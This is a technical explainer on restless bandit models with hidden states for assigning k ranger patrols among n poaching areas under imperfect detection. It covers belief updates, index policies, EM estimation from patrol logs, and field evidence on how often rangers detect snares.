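# Restless bandits with hidden states for protecting k of n targets under imperfect detection

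## Choosing which targets to protect without seeing them all

A restless bandit with hidden states is a mathematical model for repeatedly assigning a few patrols, sensors or inspectors to a larger number of places, where the places left alone keep changing unseen. For example, a ranger post may have two patrols to assign each morning among five areas of a wildlife reserve, so it has n = 5 targets and k = 2 resources. A target is active in a round if it gets a patrol and passive if it doesn't. The post can choose among ten pairs of areas, and today's choice affects what the rangers will know and find tomorrow.

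The choice is hard because of two problems that *Restless Poachers* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a study of patrol planning against poaching, calls limited and partial observability. Limited observability means that rangers learn nothing about the areas they do not visit. Partial observability means that they cannot fully trust what they learn in the areas they do visit, because a patrol and a group of poachers can spend the day in the same two-by-two-kilometre area without meeting. Extra patrols let rangers visit more areas but do not improve the quality of each search.

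Some models leave out imperfect detection. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (Meshram, Krishna and Kaza, 2026) studies targets whose condition the planner sees exactly when it chooses them and not at all otherwise. Uncertainty about a target therefore collapses at every visit and builds up again afterwards, whereas with imperfect detection it never quite goes away.

### Hidden states and beliefs

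Suppose that each area is either quiet or busy with poachers, and that it can switch overnight. The simplest random model of this is a Markov chain, in which tomorrow's condition depends, with fixed probabilities, on today's condition and nothing earlier. For example, without a patrol, a quiet area might have a 30% chance of being busy tomorrow, and a busy one a 90% chance of staying busy. With a patrol, those chances might drop to 10% and 50%. The transition matrices T0 (passive) and T1 (active) are tables of these probabilities.

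The rangers never directly see whether an area is quiet or busy, so this condition is its hidden state. Their only signal is whether a patrol reports fresh signs of poaching. For example, a patrol might report them on 60% of days in a busy area and on 10% of days in a quiet one, because rangers sometimes mistake old traces for fresh ones.

The post can use signals to form a belief, which is the probability that an area is busy given all past patrols and findings. If the belief is 0.5 and a patrol finds nothing, there was a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 probability that the area was busy and the patrol found nothing, and a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 probability that it was quiet and the patrol found nothing. Bayes' rule therefore lowers the belief to 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31. The area may change overnight at the rates for a patrolled area, so the belief the next morning is 0.31 × 0.5 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 0.22.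 If the patrol had found signs, the belief would have risen to 0.86 by evening and fallen to 0.44 by the next morning, lower than before the patrol, because the patrol's presence tends to drive poachers off. Under perfect detection, finding nothing would have shown that the area was quiet, and the belief the next morning would be 0.10.

The post also has to compare an arrest today with an arrest next week. It uses a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, and multiplies each reward by β for every round of delay. At β = 0.9, an arrest tomorrow counts as 0.9 of an arrest today, and an arrest ten days from now counts as about 0.35. One arrest a day forever then adds up to 10, so the post can compare plans that have no end date.

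A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has hidden states that change with given probabilities, actions that may alter those probabilities, signals that depend on the state by chance, rewards, and a discount factor. A solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action after any history of actions and signals to maximize the expected discounted reward. The probabilities are treated as known, and Qian and colleagues estimate them from past patrol records.

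The rangers can apply such a rule without consulting the whole logbook, which grows every day. Le Ny, Dahleh and Feron (2008) point out in *Multi-UAV Dynamic Routing with Partial Observations using Restless Bandit Allocation Indices*, a paper on scheduling unmanned aircraft, that when sites evolve independently, one probability per site captures everything in the record that is relevant to the decision. Niño-Mora (2026) uses the same reduction for radio channels with unreliable signals in *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback*. The rangers therefore need only five probabilities, which they can keep on a blackboard.

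### Bandits that stand still

The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", English slang for a slot machine, as Niño-Mora (2010) explains in *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation*. A multi-armed bandit is a collection of slot machines, and a gambler plays one of them each round. Each machine is called an arm, which corresponds to a target in this report.

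In the classical version an arm that nobody plays stands still. The lecture slides by Weber, *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, illustrate this with two arms whose rewards wait in line: 3, 10, 4, 9 and so on at one, 5, 6, 2, 15 and so on at the other. A player who first takes the 5 and the 6 finds the 3 still waiting at the other arm. Leaving an arm alone costs nothing except the discount. (A real player does not know the rewards in advance, only their probabilities.)

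Even this version long passed for unsolvable. The statistician Peter Whittle told a story that Allied analysts in the Second World War had suggested dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". Dynamic programming, the standard method, works out the value of every combination of arm states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of arms. John Gittins and David Jones found the way round this in 1974. They gave each arm an index that depends on that arm alone, and showed that always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal. For an arm in state x the index is

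$$G(x)=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t r(x_t)\,\middle|\,x_0=x\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t\,\middle|\,x_0=x\right]}$$

Here r is the reward in each state, and τ is the round in which the player stops, chosen by any rule that uses only what has happened so far. The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to τ, and the denominator is the expected discounted time up to τ. The index is therefore the best average rate of reward that the player can get from the arm by choosing when to stop.

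That freedom makes information valuable. Weber compares two drugs with unknown success rates, where all rates are equally likely at the start and β = 0.9. Drug 1 has had two successes and three failures, so its expected success rate is 0.429. Drug 2 has had six successes and seven failures, so its expected rate is 0.467. But drug 1 has the higher index, 0.5163 compared with 0.5156, so the best next move is to give drug 1 despite its lower expected rate. Fewer patients have had drug 1, so its true rate is more likely to be well above the estimate, and the doctor can stop using it if it does badly.

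The proof in Weber's slides also shows why arms must stay unchanged while they aren't being played. Suppose the gambler pays a charge for each play. The charge starts at the arm's index and is lowered whenever the index drops below it, so that continuing is always just worthwhile. No policy can make an expected profit against these charges, so a policy's expected reward is at most the charges it pays. Each arm's charges never rise. They might be 10, 10, 9, 5 at one arm and 20, 15, 7, 4 at the other. Because of discounting, the total is largest when the biggest charges are paid first: 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4. Playing the arm with the highest index produces this order and breaks even, so no other policy can earn more. The two sequences can be merged this way only if each arm stays as it was while the gambler plays the other, because an arm that changes in the meantime also changes its sequence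 of charges.

The theorem also covers only one play per round, whereas the post has two patrols to send. It applies only to discounted games that never end. *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2013) points out that the index rule is no longer optimal when there is a fixed last round.

### Bandits that move

In 1988 Whittle extended the bandit problem to let arms change state even when they aren't played, and to let the player choose any fixed number of arms per round. He called these arms restless. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) lists his examples, which include medical treatments against a virus that keeps mutating, aircraft that track enemy submarines, and workers who tire on the job and recover off it. With restless arms, ranking by an index is no longer optimal in general, and the general problem is computationally intractable.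 Whittle still proposed an index as a good approximation. An arm's index is the smallest hypothetical payment for leaving it alone that makes doing so as good as choosing it.

The ranger post's problem is restless because poachers do not wait for patrols. It is also restless in a second sense, which matters more for the mathematics. Once beliefs replace hidden states, the state of an arm is the belief written on the blackboard, and that number changes even when nobody visits or reports. Suppose the belief for an area is 0.20 and no patrol goes there. With the passive probabilities above, the belief on the next three mornings is 0.42, 0.55 and 0.63, and it keeps climbing towards 0.75. An area that starts at 0.90 drifts down to the same level. The rangers have learned nothing new about either area, but their estimates have to reflect how areas of this kind tend to change.

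Le Ny and colleagues make this argument for sensors that track moving targets. They note that earlier work used Gittins's rule to steer a radar beam among several targets, but had to assume that the targets moved so slowly that the tracker could skip the update for those outside the beam. That assumption may be tolerable for a few radar sweeps, but at the ranger post it would mean leaving 0.20 on the board for three days while the correct figure rose to 0.63.

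### The hotspot and the unvisited area

Qian and colleagues describe how rangers face this difficulty. Rangers find an area with a lot of poaching and start to patrol it often. After a while they find less, partly because of their own patrols. They must then choose between staying, which uses what they already know (exploitation), and moving to areas they have no recent information about, which lets them learn more but risks a day of finding nothing (exploration).

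With the illustrative numbers, if a patrol visits an area every day, the long-run chance that the area is busy falls to one in six, and the patrol finds signs on about 18% of days. If nobody visits, that chance rises to three in four, and the first patrol to arrive has about a 48% chance of finding signs. So rangers who keep returning to their old hotspot may be guarding an area that is no longer busy. But once they stop patrolling it, the chance that it is busy starts to rise again, and they will not see the change.

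What a patrol learns about an area goes out of date, whereas what a doctor learns about a drug in the trial stays true. With these numbers, each day without a visit shrinks the difference between the beliefs about two areas by 40%, so areas that started at 0.90 and 0.20 are at 0.76 and 0.71 after five days. Exploration therefore gives a smaller advantage than in the classical problem, and the post has to keep exploring to maintain it. The myopic policy, which protects the k targets with the highest expected reward in the current round, ignores the value of information. Whether it loses much reward as a result depends on the probabilities.

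Other kinds of bandit also deal with exploration, and Klíma and colleagues had already applied two of them to border patrols. In a stochastic bandit, each arm's rewards come from a fixed but unknown distribution, while in an adversarial bandit the rewards can change arbitrarily. Qian and colleagues reject both for poaching, because the stochastic model leaves out the effect of patrols on poachers and the adversarial model makes no use of regularities in how poachers respond, which past records can reveal. The first objection seems hard to answer, but the second assumes that attacks rarely shift much in a short time, so it would be weaker if poachers watched the patrols closely and reacted at once.

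### How the applications differ

Besides wildlife patrol, researchers have used restless bandits for aircraft surveillance, searching for targets that hide, intrusion detection in computer networks, and radio sensing. Although the models look similar, a result for one often does not carry over to another because they make different assumptions about detection, the effect of protection, and what earns a reward.

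In the aircraft model of Le Ny and colleagues, a visit shows the state of a site without error. Niño-Mora's radio model allows errors in only one direction, because a successful transmission proves that the channel was good, but a failure can happen on a good channel or a bad one. The patrol model of Qian and colleagues allows errors in both directions, through an observation matrix O that gives the probability of each signal in each hidden state. A 2011 paper by Niño-Mora and Sofía Villar studies targets that hide, so a search can find nothing even when a target is there.

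Watching a site from the air or sensing a radio channel does not change it, so T1 and T0 are the same matrix in both of those models. A ranger patrol, however, tends to reduce poaching, and its absence tends to increase it. The strongest intervention is in the network model of *Dynamic Intrusion Detection in Resource-Constrained Cyber Networks* (Liu and Zhao, 2011), where the defender repairs every component it checks and finds in an abnormal state.

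The aircraft collect a reward for visiting a site while it is in one particular state, and the radio user collects one for a successful transmission. Liu and Zhao's defender tries to limit the losses from all abnormal components, including unchecked ones. In the patrol model, by contrast, the reward depends on the attacks that rangers observe, so an unpatrolled area contributes zero whatever happens there. The objective is to catch as many attackers as possible, so deterring a poacher adds nothing to the reward. A reserve that values keeping animals alive more than making arrests would need a different reward function, which could change the best patrol schedule.

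## The wildlife patrol model for a single target

Qian and colleagues give each area of a reserve its own small model, and the limit of k patrols links these models. For a single target, the defender decides only whether to send a patrol each round.

### Attack intensity, signals and rewards

The hidden state of a target is its attack intensity, the true degree of poaching there. It has $n_s$ levels, numbered from 0 (lowest) to $n_s-1$. A patrol's observation has $n_o$ levels, numbered the same way. The defender chooses $n_s$ and $n_o$. In the simplest version, both are 2, so intensity is either low or high, and a patrol finds either nothing or an attack.

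In T1 and T0, the row gives today's level of intensity and the column gives tomorrow's. The transitions are random partly because poachers don't see every patrol and may keep working in an area that rangers have just visited. Each area can have its own matrices. In an area with a lot of game, for example, poaching is harder to reduce and quicker to increase again.

The observation matrix O has a row for each intensity and a column for each finding. Its entries reflect both the chance that poachers attack and the chance that the patrol's finding is correct. If a patrol finds nothing in a high-intensity area, the rangers may have missed an attack, or there may have been none that day. An attack found in a low-intensity area may be a false alarm or a rare real attack. An entry of O is therefore not simply a detection rate, which matters when comparing the model with field data.

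Only a patrol can earn the reward R(o). With two levels of findings, setting R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1 would give one point for each patrol that finds an attack.

Each round has a fixed order:

1. The defender decides whether to protect the target.
2. If a patrol goes, it receives a signal drawn from the row of O for today's intensity, and the defender collects R(o).
3. The intensity moves to tomorrow's level, by T1 after a patrol and by T0 otherwise.

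Qian and colleagues place the signal before the state changes, rather than after it as in textbook POMDPs, because what rangers find today depends on today's poaching. To fit rounds without a patrol into this format, they add a blank signal that arrives with certainty at every poaching intensity and therefore carries no information.

If b(s) is the belief in intensity s, the two-step update from the ranger post becomes, after a patrol with finding o:

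$$b'(s')=\frac{\sum_s b(s)\,O(s,o)\,T_1(s,s')}{\sum_s b(s)\,O(s,o)}$$

The denominator is the probability of finding o in the first place. Without a patrol there is nothing to correct for:

$$b'(s')=\sum_s b(s)\,T_0(s,s')$$

### A worked example

Qian and colleagues made up a pair of targets to compare planning methods. The first, target 0, has these matrices, with low intensity in the first row and column:

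$$T_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}\quad T_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.99&0.01\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\quad O=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

This target changes slowly. Even after a patrol, a high-intensity area has a 90% chance of staying at high intensity. But with a patrol every round, the area spends only one round in eleven at high intensity in the long run, compared with one in two with no patrols.

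Suppose the belief in high intensity is 0.5. A patrol finds nothing with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If it finds nothing, the belief drops to 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, and T1 then lowers it to 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.01, or about 0.17. If it finds an attack, the belief rises to 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89, and T1 then lowers it to 0.80. With no patrol, the belief stays at 0.5.

Most of this change in belief comes from the information the patrol gathers. The average of 0.17 and 0.80, weighted by how likely each finding is, is about 0.46, so the patrol's deterrent effect lowers the belief by only four or five percentage points on average. A second patrol that finds nothing lowers the belief from 0.17 to 0.05, and a third lowers it to 0.02.

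If the rangers then stay away, the belief drifts back:

| Rounds of neglect | Last patrol found nothing | Last patrol found an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Each round, the belief moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so half of what a patrol learned is lost after six or seven rounds. At the ranger post with five areas, where the belief moved 40% of the remaining distance each day, the same loss took less than two days. A belief that starts at 0.5 stays there, although the area itself still switches state about once in twenty rounds.

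The numbers in the right-hand column fall even under T0, which raises the intensity only in comparison with T1. From a belief of 0.80, a round without a patrol leads to 0.77, while another patrol would lead to 0.72 on average.

### Learning the matrices from patrol records

The defender chooses the number of levels and the rewards, but must estimate the three matrices and the starting belief π from the patrol log. For each round, the log lists whether a patrol went and what it found. If it also listed the true intensity, the defender could estimate the matrices and π by counting. For example, the estimate of how often a patrol calms a busy area would be the share of patrolled high-intensity rounds that were followed by a low-intensity round.

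Qian and colleagues handle the missing column with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for estimating models with hidden variables. EM starts from a guess at all the matrices and uses it to calculate how probable each intensity was in each round, given the whole log. It then counts as before, except that a round with a 70% probability of high intensity counts as 0.7 of a high round. The resulting shares become the next guess, and the procedure repeats until the estimates barely change. The final estimates may be better than similar ones without being the best overall, so it is sensible to try several starting guesses.

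The calculation in the middle is the forward-backward step, which Qian (2016), in *Handling Attacker's Preference in Security Domains*, a doctoral thesis, sets out in full. Take a log of L rounds, with action $a_t$ (1 for a patrol, 0 for none) and finding $o_t$ in round t. Let $w_j(t)$ be $O(j,o_t)$ if a patrol went in round t, and 1 if none did. The forward quantity $f_j(t)$ is the probability of all findings up to round t together with intensity j in that round:

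$$f_j(1)=\pi_j\,w_j(1),\qquad f_j(t+1)=w_j(t+1)\sum_i f_i(t)\,T_{a_t}(i,j)$$

This is the belief update again, without the division. The backward quantity $g_i(t)$ is the probability of all findings after round t if the intensity in round t was i:

$$g_i(L)=1,\qquad g_i(t)=\sum_j T_{a_t}(i,j)\,w_j(t+1)\,g_j(t+1)$$

Multiplying the two gives the probability of each intensity, and of each pair of successive intensities, in the light of the whole log:

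$$p_t(i)=\frac{f_i(t)\,g_i(t)}{\sum_k f_k(t)\,g_k(t)},\qquad p_t(i,j)=\frac{f_i(t)\,T_{a_t}(i,j)\,w_j(t+1)\,g_j(t+1)}{\sum_k f_k(t)\,g_k(t)}$$

The new guesses are ratios of these fractional counts:

$$T_1(i,j)\leftarrow\frac{\sum_{t<L,\;a_t=1}p_t(i,j)}{\sum_{t<L,\;a_t=1}p_t(i)},\qquad O(i,o)\leftarrow\frac{\sum_{a_t=1,\;o_t=o}p_t(i)}{\sum_{a_t=1}p_t(i)}$$

The formula for T0 is the one for T1 with the sums over rounds without a patrol, and the new π is $p_1$.

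In a three-round example, a patrol finds an attack in round 1, nobody patrols in round 2, and a patrol finds nothing in round 3. The first guess uses target 0's matrices and a starting belief of 0.5. The forward pass gives a probability of 0.80 that intensity was high in round 2, as before. The round 3 patrol is also evidence about round 2, because it finds nothing with probability 0.235 if round 2 was high and 0.865 if it was low. These two probabilities are the backward quantity for round 2, and including them lowers the estimate for that round to 0.52. The estimate is 0.74 for round 1 and 0.43 for round 3.

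EM then re-estimates the matrices from the counts. The chance that high intensity turns low rises from 0.10 to 0.29 with a patrol and from 0.05 to 0.19 without one. The chance of finding an attack at high intensity falls from 0.80 to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.43), or 0.63. When an attack is followed by an empty patrol, the poachers may have left or the rangers may have missed them, so EM attributes the change partly to the transition matrices and partly to O. Determining how much belongs to each requires a much longer log.

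### Rarely visited targets

The formulas still work when the log has a gap, because $w_j(t)$ is 1 there, but gaps leave less information for estimation. T1 and O depend only on rounds with a patrol, so an area with few visits has little data for either. Such an area has plenty of rounds for estimating T0, but the only evidence about them comes from the patrols before and after each gap.

Suppose the true T0 is either target 0's matrix, with a 5% chance of switching each round, or a faster one, with a 20% chance. Under both, the probability of an attack approaches 0.5 in the long run. If a patrol finds nothing and the target is then neglected for three rounds, the next patrol finds an attack 28% of the time under the slow matrix and 40% under the fast one. After twenty rounds of neglect, the chances are 42% and 45%. Telling the matrices apart therefore takes well over ten times as many visits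 when they are twenty rounds apart as when they are three rounds apart, and those visits also take longer to accumulate.

If nobody has ever visited an area, the updates for T1 and O have zero in the denominator, and the update for T0 returns its input matrix unchanged. The estimate would appear to the defender to have converged, but it would only be the starting guess. Rangers could avoid this by pooling the logs of similar areas, but they could then no longer estimate rich and poor areas separately, and the difference between them may be what the rangers most need to know.

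Gaps in the log can also bias the estimates, depending on how the post chose its patrols. EM does not need to model that choice if it depended only on earlier log entries. But if rangers followed unrecorded tips from villagers, there was more poaching in the patrolled rounds than the log would predict, and the estimates will be biased.

Finer levels need more data too. A model with two levels of intensity and two of findings has seven free parameters to estimate for each target, and one with five of each has 64. In simulations by Qian and colleagues, the two-level model had the highest reward after 100 rounds of learning because larger models overfitted. After 1,000 rounds, which would take almost three years at one round a day, the larger models did slightly better.

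### How often rangers miss snares

The 0.8 in target 0's matrix is invented. Field experiments give some idea of a realistic value, at least for snares, the wire loops that poachers use to catch animals. Researchers can hide a known number of dummy snares and measure what fraction searchers find.

*Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* (O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2018) measured how often searchers found snares in Keo Seima, a forest reserve in eastern Cambodia. Teams with hunting experience placed 115 single snares or lines of snares in 22 plots of one square kilometre. Two other teams then searched each plot separately, walking about two kilometres wherever they thought best. The first search found 21 of the 115 and the second found 25, for an average detection rate of 20%. Together they found 35. Detection was unexpectedly higher in dense evergreen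 forest (26%) than in more open mixed forest (15%), perhaps because difficult ground forces hunters and searchers onto the same paths.

*Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability* (Ibbett, Milner-Gulland and Beale, 2020) describes an experiment in the same reserve with more snares and controlled search times. Local guides set 886 dummy snares in 0.25 km² squares, and teams of three searched each square three times, for 15 to 90 minutes. The teams found a snare on 535 of 2,661 opportunities, again 20%. On a first search, the chance of finding a given snare was about 8% after 15 minutes, 20% after 60 minutes and 30% after 90 minutes.

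These are rates per snare, but O uses the probability that a patrol finds at least one snare. If high intensity means seven snares in a quarter of a square kilometre, and an hour's search finds each one independently with probability 0.2, the patrol finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁷, or 0.79, which is almost exactly the figure for target 0. But the areas in Qian and colleagues' model may be sixteen times as large. A patrol that spent 15 minutes on each quarter of a square kilometre would search for four hours and find each snare with probability 0.08. Its chance of finding at least one would be 44% if the whole area held seven snares, and 8% if it held one.

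With those two numbers in place of 0.8 and 0.1, an empty patrol at target 0 lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.35 instead of 0.17. After three empty patrols in a row, the belief is 0.15 instead of 0.02. Rangers who relied on the original matrix would leave far too early.

Even this is probably optimistic, because detections of nearby snares aren't independent. *Comparing law enforcement monitoring data and research data suggests an underestimation* (Harmsen, Mbau and colleagues, 2021) found that neck snares in a Kenyan conservancy were tightly clustered, with a median distance of 12 metres to the nearest neighbour. Seven snares in one thicket therefore give a patrol closer to one chance of detection than to seven independent chances. Ibbett and colleagues found that a snare near others was easier to detect, which partly offsets this.

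The dummy snares also reveal a problem with how the model treats repeated patrols. It assumes that two patrols at the same intensity are independent observations of the target, so a second empty patrol is as informative as the first. In the data of O'Kelly and colleagues, the second team found 11 of the 21 snares that the first had found, but only 14 of the 94 that it had missed. Some snares are hard to find, and two teams tend to look in the same places. Ibbett and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their teams found 17% of snares that no earlier team had found, 33% of those that one had found and 54% of those that two had. They suspect that footprints and cut branches from earlier searches helped. These traces would matter less on a real patrol, which removes the snares it finds, but a snare in a place where nobody thinks to look would still be there after many patrols.

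This makes it harder to learn O from a log. O'Kelly and colleagues fitted two standard statistical models to their counts, as one would have to do with real snares. The model that used only the counts estimated a detection rate of 28% and 3.4 snares or snare lines per plot. The true values were 20% and 5.2, which fell within the model's wide margin of uncertainty. The model that also used the overlap between the two teams' finds estimated 48% and 2.0. In that model, more overlap implies a higher detection rate, but the teams' finds overlapped partly because some snares were easy for both to find. EM also has no independent check on its estimates, so it would probably make a similar error and estimate low poaching and high detection from a run of empty patrols.

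O may also depend on who patrols, but the patrol model lets it vary only by target, not by patrol. In the experiment of Ibbett and colleagues, three searchers made over 40% of all detections, and the best was an employee of a conservation organisation who had hunted as a child. Such people are apparently easy to identify, since colleagues judged each other's ability better than their own. The snare experiments also measured only misses, so the rate at which rangers report poaching in an area that has none, which belongs in the first row of O, is still a guess.

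For savannah, Harmsen and colleagues quote a much lower detection rate of 3–4%. It comes from Rija's 2017 thesis, *Spatial Pattern of Illegal Activities and the Impact on Wildlife Populations*, which tested ordinary ranger patrols in the Serengeti with dummy snares over three months. This rate should not go into O unadjusted, because rangers recovered no dummies in two of the zones, which Rija takes as a sign that no patrols went there. In the patrol model, a snare in an unpatrolled area belongs to a passive round, where the defender knows it gets no signal, and does not count as a missed detection.

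### Sightings that never reach the log

Rangers also have to record what they find, and Harmsen and colleagues checked how often they do. The conservancy's observation book had eight sightings of poachers in four months, about two a month for a force of 65. The researchers interviewed 31 of the rangers, and the 29 who gave a figure reported about 76 sightings a month between them. Several rangers often see the same poachers, but even if every sighting had four witnesses, the total would be about 19 a month. About a third of those interviewed admitted, openly or by implication, that they did not report poachers they saw. Snares that rangers removed on daily patrols also went unrecorded.

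If rangers left out a constant share of what they saw, EM would learn a lower detection rate and the patrol model's beliefs would still be right. But underreporting is likely to be most common where poaching is heaviest, because the rangers at this conservancy are unarmed, the poachers usually come in groups of three or more with machetes or spears, and rangers gave slow reinforcements as one reason for not reporting. In the worst case, an area with large gangs would produce fewer reports than one with a few lone trappers, and a model that assumes more findings at higher poaching intensity would send patrols to the wrong place.

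Poachers who adapt to the timetable cause a different error. Most of the rangers who had an opinion thought their patrols were predictable, and they believed poachers came mainly at night, when the number of rangers on the move fell from 23 to 4. If daytime patrols push poachers into the night, rangers log fewer findings after each patrol. EM would then estimate a T1 in which patrols reduce poaching, although the poachers had only become harder to see.

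## Planning for all wildlife targets at once

A patrol sent to one area is unavailable to the others, so knowing each area's matrices is not enough to place the patrols. In principle, the ranger post can combine the n single-target models into one large POMDP, the joint problem, whose solution would be the best possible patrol plan. Qian and colleagues set up this problem but report an exact solution only for two targets and one patrol.

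### Joint states, actions and signals

A joint state lists the attack intensity of every target, and a joint action is a choice of k targets to protect. Each protected target gives one of $n_o$ findings and every other target gives the blank signal, so a joint action can lead to $n_o^k$ different signal patterns. Once the defender has chosen, the targets change and give signals independently of one another. The joint probabilities are therefore products of single-target probabilities, and the rewards add up:

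$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}T^{(i)}_{a_i}(s_i,s_i'),\qquad P(o\mid s,a)=\prod_{i:\,a_i=1}O^{(i)}(s_i,o_i),\qquad R=\sum_{i:\,a_i=1}R(o_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if target i is active and 0 if it is passive, and the superscript marks the matrices of target i.

Qian and colleagues pair target 0, the slow target from the worked example above, with a target 1 that changes faster and gives less reliable signals:

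$$T_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.6\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\quad T_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}\quad O=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

If both targets are at high intensity and the only patrol goes to target 0, both are still high in the next round with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The table shows how many of each part the joint problem has when intensity and findings each have two levels. A branch is one joint action and one signal pattern that can follow it.

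| | n = 2, k = 1 | n = 10, k = 3 | n = 20, k = 3 | n = 20, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint states, $n_s^n$ | 4 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Joint actions, $\binom{n}{k}$ | 2 | 120 | 1,140 | 38,760 |
| Signal patterns per action, $n_o^k$ | 2 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Branches per round | 4 | 960 | 9,120 | 2,480,640 |
| Branches three rounds ahead | 64 | 885 million | 7.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |

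Qian and colleagues count 960 possible observations for ten targets and three patrols. Multiplying this figure by the 120 actions would count the choice of targets twice, because each observation already identifies the three targets patrolled. With three levels each of intensity and findings, instead of two, the ten targets have 59,049 joint states and 3,240 branches per round.

Perfect detection would not reduce these numbers. Each visit would reveal one of two intensities instead of giving one of two findings, so there would still be eight possible patterns for three patrols.

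### Ten beliefs instead of 1,023

A belief over 1,024 joint states has 1,023 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to one. The ranger post still needs only one number per area, so ten in all, because the product form of the joint problem carries over to the belief. Suppose that the joint belief is a product of single-target beliefs $b_i$, as it is when the post starts with a separate estimate for each area. After one round, with $w_i(s_i)$ equal to $O^{(i)}(s_i,o_i)$ for a protected target and 1 for any other, the new joint belief is proportional to

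$$\sum_{s}\prod_{i=1}^{n}b_i(s_i)\,w_i(s_i)\,T^{(i)}_{a_i}(s_i,s_i')=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{s_i}b_i(s_i)\,w_i(s_i)\,T^{(i)}_{a_i}(s_i,s_i')$$

The two sides are equal because each factor involves only one target's state. The right-hand side is again a product, and its factors are the single-target updates the post already performs.

The limit of k patrols does not disturb this, because the choice of areas follows from the log and adds no evidence to it.

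The number of operations in a general belief update grows with the square of the number of states, as Galesloot, Simão and colleagues (2023) note in *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs*, a paper on planning for teams of agents. Ten targets with two states each have 1,024 joint states, so a joint update takes about a million operations, while updating each target separately takes a few dozen in total.

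All this assumes that the areas are independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring ones. In the thesis version of the patrol model, Qian concedes that poaching in adjacent areas may be correlated. Suppose a single gang works in one of two areas, with equal probability. The post would write 0.5 on the blackboard for each, and multiplying them would give a 25% chance that both areas are busy, although that is impossible. If a patrol then found fresh signs in one area, the belief about the other should fall to zero, but the blackboard would still show 0.5. The post would need all 1,023 numbers to fully represent such links among ten areas.

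### Why planning stays hard

The post can patrol only k of the n areas at a time, so the value of visiting one area depends on the beliefs about the others. If it had a patrol for every area, the joint problem would split into n separate ones.

With just one round left, the value of the best choice for Qian and colleagues' pair of targets cannot be written as a sum of one function of each target's belief. Let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be the beliefs that targets 0 and 1 are at high intensity, and let each attack found earn one point. A patrol earns an expected $0.1+0.7x_0$ points at target 0 and $0.3+0.4x_1$ at target 1, so the value of the best choice is the larger of the two. If $x_0=0$, a fall in $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers this value by 0.12 points. If $x_0=0.5$, the same fall lowers it by only 0.05, because the patrol goes to target 0 instead.

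The defender therefore needs a value for each combination of beliefs. Rounding each of ten beliefs to the nearest tenth would still leave 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, combinations. Krishna, Meshram and Kaza (2026) also keep one belief per location in *Optimal Threshold Type Policies for Partially Observable Restless Bandits*, which models wildlife sensors with limited battery power and perfect detection. They still judge it intractable to compute the optimal values directly when there are many locations.

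### Exact planning with vectors

Exact methods avoid rounding by working with plans instead of beliefs. A plan fixes the first joint action, and then a further plan for each signal pattern that may follow. Its value in each joint state is a fixed number, so a list of these numbers, called a vector, describes the plan completely. If $\alpha_o$ is the vector of the plan to follow after signal pattern o, the vector of the whole plan is

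$$\alpha(s)=R(s,a)+\beta\sum_{o}P(o\mid s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha_o(s')$$

where R(s, a) is the expected reward of action a in state s. At belief b the plan is worth the average of its vector, weighted by the probabilities in b, and the best plan is the one with the highest average. Value iteration starts with plans for one round and lengthens them by a round at a time.

For the pair of targets there are two one-round plans and eight two-round plans. With β = 0.9, the vectors of the two-round plans are:

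| First patrol | Next, after no finding | Next, after an attack | Both low | Only target 1 high | Only target 0 high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 0 | Target 0 | Target 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Target 0 | Target 1 | Target 0 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| Target 0 | Target 1 | Target 1 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| Target 0 | Target 0 | Target 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1.32 | 1.41 |
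| Target 1 | Target 1 | Target 1 | 0.68 | 1.19 | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| Target 1 | Target 0 | Target 1 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Target 1 | Target 0 | Target 0 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| Target 1 | Target 1 | Target 0 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 1.33 |

The entry 1.42 in the second row, for example, is for a patrol that starts at target 0 when only that target is high. The patrol scores an expected 0.8 points on this first visit. With probability 0.8 it finds an attack and returns to target 0, where its expected score is 0.73. Otherwise it moves to target 1, where its expected score is 0.54. The total is 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.54).

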